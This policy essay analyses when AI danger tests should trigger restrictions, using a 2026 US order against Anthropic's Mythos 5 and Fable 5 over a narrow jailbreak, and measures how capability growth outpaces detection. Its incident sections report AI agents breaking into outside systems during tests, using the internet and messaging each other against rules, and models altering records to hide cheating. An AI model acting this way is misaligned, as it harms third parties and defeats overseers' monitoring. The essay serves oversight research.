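Whether to act on an 8% probability depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The test flags eleven safe models for every dangerous one it catches, so restricting every flagged model is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model does more than eleven times as much harm as restricting a safe one. More generally, if *C* is the harm from restricting a safe model and *L* is the net harm from leaving a dangerous one alone, restriction is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*).

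Testers can also change how easily the test raises an alarm. Suppose a more demanding rule flags only 1% of safe models but catches only 60% of dangerous ones. The table compares the two rules for 10,000 models, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1 unit.

| | Sensitive rule | Demanding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 40 |
| Safe models flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Total cost if each miss costs 20 | 1,190 | 899 |
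| Total cost if each miss costs 100 | 1,990 | 4,099 |

The sensitive rule is better when a miss is more than about 30 times as harmful as a false alarm. People who disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be can therefore accept the same test results but want different alarm levels.

The probability of danger needed to justify a response also depends on how much harm the response would do if the alarm were false. People can reasonably leave a building for an alarm that is usually false because walking outside takes little effort. If withdrawing a safe model does a fifth as much harm as leaving a dangerous one in use, withdrawal makes sense above a probability of about 17%. A short delay that does a hundredth as much harm makes sense from about 1%, provided the extra testing would find the danger. An 8% chance would justify the delay but not the withdrawal.

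The people who decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm may not bear the consequences of both false alarms and missed dangers. A company loses sales when it holds back a safe model, while much of the harm from a dangerous one falls on other people, so the company may be tempted to demand too much evidence. An official who expects blame for a disaster but not for a company's lost revenue may be tempted to demand too little.

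### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US government faced this kind of decision in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organizations for defending software. Within two days, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the White House that users could jailbreak Fable, or get round its safeguards with unusual prompts. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

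According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. Dario Amodei told them the problem was limited and specific. The officials then reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply by disabling both models for every customer. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

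### What evidence the two sides gave

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why he thought so. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account of the government's position from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled "operability of a cyber weapon". He claimed that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

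Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had used the technique to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic then repeated the exercise with other models. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

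This is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous, though the company that ran the tests had a large commercial interest in the outcome. More than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* later put the number above 100. But the comparison doesn't show whether the same technique, developed further, could have unlocked abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and officials had very little time to check this themselves.

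The officials already distrusted Anthropic. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, Anthropic had given them a list of 111 organizations that would receive early access to Mythos, and later disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic revoked its access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name.

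This history helps explain why a narrow finding alarmed the government so much. If officials already thought Anthropic was careless, the report would worry them more than it would worry someone who trusted the company. Their experience was much more relevant to whether Mythos might reach the wrong people than to whether Fable's safeguards had failed.

The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the release. Officials complained that Anthropic had not waited for a clearing house planned under an executive order of 2 June, although the order's review process was voluntary. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

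Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, answered questions about the decision at a congressional hearing in July. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

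### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs an export licence, without first making a public rule. He cited one power that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that covers goods and technology that foreign military intelligence might obtain.

Rozenshtein thinks this legal framework is at least plausible on its face, but lawyers have raised serious doubts about using it to restrict access to a model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department did not count remote use of software as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department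 lacked this power. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who uses Fable over the internet never receives its code or the numbers that make up the model. The government might answer that a rival could copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, but the regulations don't generally count a potential transfer of technology as an export. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

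### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

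Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing Fable looks even weaker, but this account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic.

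The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Even before June, Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to reject many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, which it called a safety margin. Testers deciding whether to flag a whole model face the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed dangers. However, a user whose request is blocked by mistake loses very little, because an older model answers instead.

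On the public evidence, the order was an overreaction to Amazon's findings, though the government may have evidence it has not released. The underlying model, Mythos 5, could still do harm. Anthropic says it is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards kept that ability from the public.

### The case against acting early

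Critics of the order included people who want more government oversight of AI. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a writer who says they support every serious attempt at such oversight argues that the shutdown did not improve safety, because defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems while attackers could still use other models. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, likewise concludes that the order hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground.

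Other critics object to the power itself. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government can now shut down an AI company's product whenever somebody finds one. Anthropic similarly warned on 12 June that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. If every model has some narrow jailbreak, officials learn almost nothing about which models are dangerous by finding one.

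Some critics blame the people who raised the alarm. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, attributed the episode to Amodei's "fear mongering". Adam Thierer of R Street agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but saw the order as a step towards politicised, centralised control of computing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave critics more reason to suspect political motives by using the occasion to celebrate an earlier decision to bar Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

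These are good arguments against withdrawing a widely used model on thin evidence. They are weaker against a short delay before release, when no hospital or bank yet depends on the model. A mistaken restriction is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. Anthropic switched Fable back on after less than three weeks, whereas nobody could recall a dangerous model once its files had spread. But restrictions can become permanent. In late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the White House's request, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

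A harsh response may also affect what companies tell the government next time. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict their models if they don't use the voluntary review process. The threat may persuade some developers to share their models early, but others may decide that reporting a weakness is too risky.

### Commitments that companies make in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if a model shows a particular ability. Holden Karnofsky gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help. The danger thresholds in companies' safety frameworks work in much the same way.

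Such a commitment gives a cautious employee the objective justification that Grace describes. A head of security who wants to delay a release can cite the company's own rule rather than defend a personal judgement. People can also argue about the rule before a valuable product depends on the outcome.

The developer has to act on a warning, usually from its own tests, and competition is the main thing that could stop it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company weakened this pledge, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a pause achieves little if a less careful rival moves ahead. But the pledge now matters least in a close race, when developers have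 the strongest reasons to neglect safety. It also depends on knowing how far ahead Anthropic is, which is hard to judge when rivals keep their newest models private.

### Pausing together

Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the company would not slow down or pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up.

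In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a way around this problem. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are notified and pause related work too. Researchers then study the danger and prepare safeguards. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or a legal requirement.

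All the leading developers have to act, and most of them would be acting on evidence about another developer's model. They would need to trust the tests and believe that their rivals had really stopped. Alaga and Schuett also warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law. A legal requirement to stop would solve that problem within one country but would not bind developers elsewhere.

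The companies would also have to agree on how serious a warning is. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale could have made the argument in June more precise, but officials would have good reason to check the scores themselves, because the companies are drafting the scale for their own products.

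### Preparing for an emergency

Governments can also prepare for warnings that no company has promised to act on. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency: a powerful system becomes able to escape human control, foreign actors steal a model, or users get round the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. The third scenario is close to what officials feared in June 2026, apart from the type of weapon.

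When the government has to act, the evidence might come from a company, a foreign ally, an intelligence agency or a member of the public. A plan would name the people who check a report and the official who decides, and would list responses milder than a complete shutdown. Unclear legal powers, a lack of technical staff or disagreement between agencies could stop the government from acting. In the weeks before the June order, officials at the Defense Department, CIA and National Security Agency wanted export controls, while others in the administration thought them too drastic.

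Exercises could expose practical mistakes before an emergency. Lutnick's order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models for two weeks, and Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An exercise with the company would probably have revealed this. It would probably also have shown officials that their order would shut the models down for everybody, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones.

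Anthropic has since promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. This would give officials more time to check a report like Amazon's. They would still need to decide in advance what evidence would justify a shutdown and what a company must do to end one. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate those terms after its models were offline.

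## Whether detection keeps pace with development

Developers usually keep improving their models while officials check a warning and decide how to respond. A test result can therefore be accurate for the model tested but out of date for the models companies have by the time anybody acts. Longer delays and faster progress make the result more outdated.

### Growth during a delay

Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *D* months. During a delay of *L* months it grows by a factor of

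2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, 4.8 in nine months and 8 in a year.

*L* is the time between when an ability appears and when someone responds to it. It includes the wait for the next test, the analysis of the results and the decision. Suppose a company tests its newest model every three months, analyses the results for two weeks and takes another month to decide what to do. If an ability appears just after a test, nobody responds to it for four and a half months, and in that time capability grows by a factor of 2.2. If it appears midway between tests, the delay is three months.

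According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so test runs should finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart them because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Several people then review the runs in which the model may have cheated. METR also has too few staff to measure every important model. By May 2026, it had not measured GPT-5.5, which had just exceeded UK AISI's trends for hacking.

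Because capability grows during the delay, an alarm has to go off well below the level that people fear. Suppose a government considers a model dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. With a delay of four and a half months, the alarm has to go off at tasks of about 18 hours. With a delay of nine months, it has to go off at about 8 hours, so a slow response adds false alarms from harmless models as well as danger.

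If the doubling time of capability halves, the delay in responding has to halve too, or the old safety margin will be too small. A regulator that planned for a doubling time of eight months and a delay of a year would have to respond within six months if capability began to double every four months.

The formula is a simplification. A company's best model improves in steps, so a three-month delay may bring no new model or a much better one. Doubling the length of task a model can complete doesn't double the harm it could do. The formula is most useful for comparing delays and showing how much a safety margin depends on the assumed speed of progress.

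### Measured doubling times

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated recent models on a larger set of tasks and reported a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). Progress seems to have sped up, but the estimates for the shorter periods are based on fewer models, so each model affects the result more. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the period since 2024.

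The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks shortened the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and lengthened GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend became steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new set is an improvement but says its tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

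UK AISI had to revise its estimate for hacking more sharply. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

The table applies these estimates to delays of different lengths.

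| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 9 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |
| UK AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 3.8 times | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.6 times | 4.3 times | 6.9 times |
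| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 times | 8.4 times | 17 times |

For a three-month delay, the estimates are close enough that a regulator could plan for the highest without much extra cost, but for a one-year delay the highest is six times the lowest. A regulator with long delays therefore needs a much more accurate estimate of the speed of progress.

Some evidence supports a doubling time near four months. UK AISI calculated from METR's results that the horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This is close to UK AISI's own figure for hacking, although the two skills overlap. When UK AISI repeated its February calculation leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

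METR's and UK AISI's tasks are too short for the newest models, so neither group can easily update its estimate. Only six of the hacking tasks UK AISI uses for its estimate take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a low limit on tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time once UK AISI removed it. UK AISI can tell that both models were ahead of the trend, but not reliably how far.

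### How long hard tests last

Other difficult tests have quickly become too easy for the best models. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

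In under six months, ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training, became much less useful as a test of AI models. No leading model scored above 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software and 99.9% with software that included memory features designed by OpenAI. Only the 62.7% score is fairly comparable with those of earlier models, but the higher score suggests that the puzzles may already be too easy to measure further progress by models using such software.

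These are tests of mathematics and reasoning, so high scores on them don't by themselves indicate danger. But a test of a dangerous ability could become too easy just as quickly, and testers need time to build its replacement. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the practice network that it wrongly expected to last through 2026. With a doubling time of four months, the length of task that models can complete grows 2.4 times in five months. Testers therefore have to design tasks for models that nobody has seen. For a test to be hard on the day they finish it, its tasks must be more than 2.4 times as long as those models could complete when work began. For it to stay hard for another year, they must be about 19 times as long.

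Measuring how long people need for such tasks also becomes more expensive. Having three people attempt each of twenty 16-hour tasks takes 960 hours of skilled work. After a year of growth at this rate, the equivalent tasks would take 128 hours each, and measuring them would take 7,680 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

A test can also stop registering progress because it contains mistakes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems in which models have to repair real software. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). A model that solved all 500 correctly might therefore score only about 84%, and someone watching scores level off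 could easily conclude that progress had slowed.

### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

In 2026 several companies learned that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. The dates show how long people took to notice the break-ins and tell others. A technical report by OpenAI gives the dates for the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case of the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Anthropic gave dates for its incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) covers Google's case.

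| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the company knew | When the affected party was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's models, three organizations | From April | Anthropic, in a later review | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
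| Anthropic's model, a fourth case | January | Anthropic, while preparing material for METR | August | By 9 September |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Irregular, which ran the tests | End of July | No date given |

The attack on Hugging Face had the shortest lag because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. Capability that doubles every four months grows only about 5% in nine days.

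But OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a hacking test, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders took a compromised service offline, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says its incident managers did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages, and acknowledges that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

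It took 55 days from 26 May to recognise the problem. People had seen the development without understanding it. Agents that share what they learn can do more than the same agents working alone, so the messages were evidence of a new ability as well as a breach of the rules.

The Australian case shows how delays add up. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach in its records and another 29 to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it was sent. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated its impact as low and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The Australian AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after a minister's aide texted to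 ask whether anyone had told it.

News of the breach took 93 days to reach the prime minister's office, long enough for capability to grow by a factor of about 1.7 if it doubles every four months. A legal deadline would have helped only a little. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 15 days of discovery, as California requires for the incidents its law covers, Services Australia would have learned of the breach about two weeks sooner.

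OpenAI's reporting rules may have contributed to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that incidents affecting other organizations go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track" for publication. Delaying publication while a flaw is open is sensible because the details could help other attackers, but that risk is a poor reason to delay privately telling the affected organization.

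Google decided not to announce its case, and confirmed it in September only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The Irish Times reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure because its model had caused no damage, and that it made sure the three companies knew. Google says the model stopped in each case after identifying the target as real. That may have made the breaches harmless, but without disclosure, outside researchers could not see that models from several developers were behaving in similar ways during tests, or study the pattern.

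### What these lags leave out

Most of the discoveries had the same cause, so the lags don't show the normal speed of detection. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular told Google about the May incidents after learning of the same attack. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of past runs that it completed in the following weeks. If Hugging Face had not caught the intruders, the other breaches might have remained unknown for much longer.

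When a company finds old incidents by searching its records, the lag between an incident and its discovery mainly depends on how long before the search the incident happened. If Anthropic had started its search in October instead of July, the lag for its April breaches would have been about six months instead of three. The two organizations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed anything.

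Undetected incidents are missing from the data, which makes the average lag between a breach and its discovery look too short. Suppose one breach happens each month, and companies find half after one month and the other half after a year. Somebody who counted the known cases after six months would find an average lag of one month, when the true average is six and a half.

Anthropic's fourth case shows how easily this can happen. The company had used an AI agent to search for test runs with internet access, partly so it could disclose any incidents quickly. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened*, the search missed a group of transcripts, one of which contained a breach from January. A table made on 30 July would have shown a longest lag of under four months, but the January breach went unnoticed for six to eight months. Capability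 grows 2.8 to 4 times in that period if it doubles every four months.

Outsiders have also had to reveal an incident. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings before then, according to Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

These incidents also show only how long misconduct went unnoticed, and a gain in capability could take more or less time to notice. A gain in hacking skill might be noticed sooner, because companies test for it before release, whereas nobody was looking for most of these breaches. Anthropic's first three breaches used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so they were not much evidence of new skill. On the other hand, a break-in leaves traces on the victim's computer, and the victim has a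 reason to investigate. If a model becomes much better at AI research inside the company that built it, there is no outside victim to notice. For that kind of gain, the months that passed before companies searched their own records are probably a better guide than Hugging Face's quick response.

### The case that monitoring can keep up

The best evidence that monitors could keep up is that overall progress has been fairly predictable. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The top score was 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the top score was rising by about 15 points a year. Adding that rate to GPT-5's score gives a prediction of about 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual score.

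With a forecast this accurate, a regulator could estimate how capable the leading models will be in a year, order harder tests now and hire people to run them. It could also set its safety margin in advance. Nine months of delay would mean about 11 points on the index, more than the difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.

The trend has been steady only since 2024, though. Epoch found that the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A forecast made in April 2024 using the old rate would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, which is the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index shows a change of speed clearly after a year or two of new data, which is late for anyone setting a safety margin.

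Automated testing could also shorten the delay. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three breaches by the next day, far faster than people could have read the records. A company could automatically test each new version of a model every week during training, which would catch gains like those UK AISI found in the later version of Mythos Preview. For the example company that tests every three months, weekly tests would cut the longest delay from four and a half months to about seven and a half weeks. Capability would then grow by a factor of about 1.3 before the company responded, instead of 2.2.

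The month spent on the decision would make up more than half of the remaining delay. The company could shorten it by agreeing in advance on what to do at each score, as Karnofsky proposed, or it could pause work on the model until it decides. A pause does not stop other companies, but it keeps the model from improving in the meantime, which is why OpenAI's pause over Astra was useful even though the evidence was still preliminary.

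Automated reviews can also miss things, as Anthropic's first search did. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide their cheating from a test. Automated review is still worthwhile, because no company can employ enough people to read billions of records. But people should regularly check a sample that the software did not select, and outsiders should do some of the checking.

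Some tests will remain slow even if software improves, because they depend on physical processes, such as cell growth, that a faster AI system wouldn't speed up. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory took about eight weeks, and the report on it appeared six months later.

### The record of forecasts

People who forecast AI progress for a living have mostly underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A regulator that planned its tests around the median expert's forecast would probably finish them too late.

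Forecasts from past trends have done better for overall scores than for particular skills, and GPT-6 Astra is an example of both. One skill that matters to monitors is how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, because people and software can check written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon for tasks done without written reasoning. Their median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

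The same researchers tested Astra a few months later. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon without chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks. Even 8 minutes is longer than they had predicted for 2028, and the likeliest range includes their prediction for 2030. Yet Astra was within about a point of the trend on Epoch's index.

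A regulator that trusted the index could therefore still have relied on a safeguard that Astra had already weakened, years earlier than expected. Forecasts of the average are more useful for deciding how often to test and how much to spend.

### If progress slows

Some people expect monitoring to become easier because progress will slow. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. One argument for a slowdown is that companies can't keep increasing the share of training compute they devote to reinforcement learning. Raising that share from 1% to 50% provides fifty times as much compute for reinforcement learning without buying any chips. After that, the share can at most double, so further growth has to come mainly from more chips or better methods.

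In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, on the condition that it arrives this century. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even if LeCun and the experts are right, it would make little difference to monitoring in the next few years, because a model can be good enough at hacking to be dangerous long before it meets that definition.

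A slowdown would help a great deal. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, capability would grow by a factor of 2.2 during a nine-month delay instead of 4.8. METR's data cannot show whether a slowdown is about to happen. METR says it has seen no evidence of slowing, but also that a curve that eventually levels off looks like steady exponential growth in its early stages. Small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. Because METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models well, a slowdown that began this year could be hard to detect.

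A regulator has to choose a safety margin before it knows how fast capability is growing. If it takes nine months to respond to an alarm and assumes that capability doubles every eight months when it actually doubles every four, it will respond when capability is already 2.2 times the danger threshold. If it assumes four months and the real figure is eight, its alarm will go off about nine months earlier than necessary.
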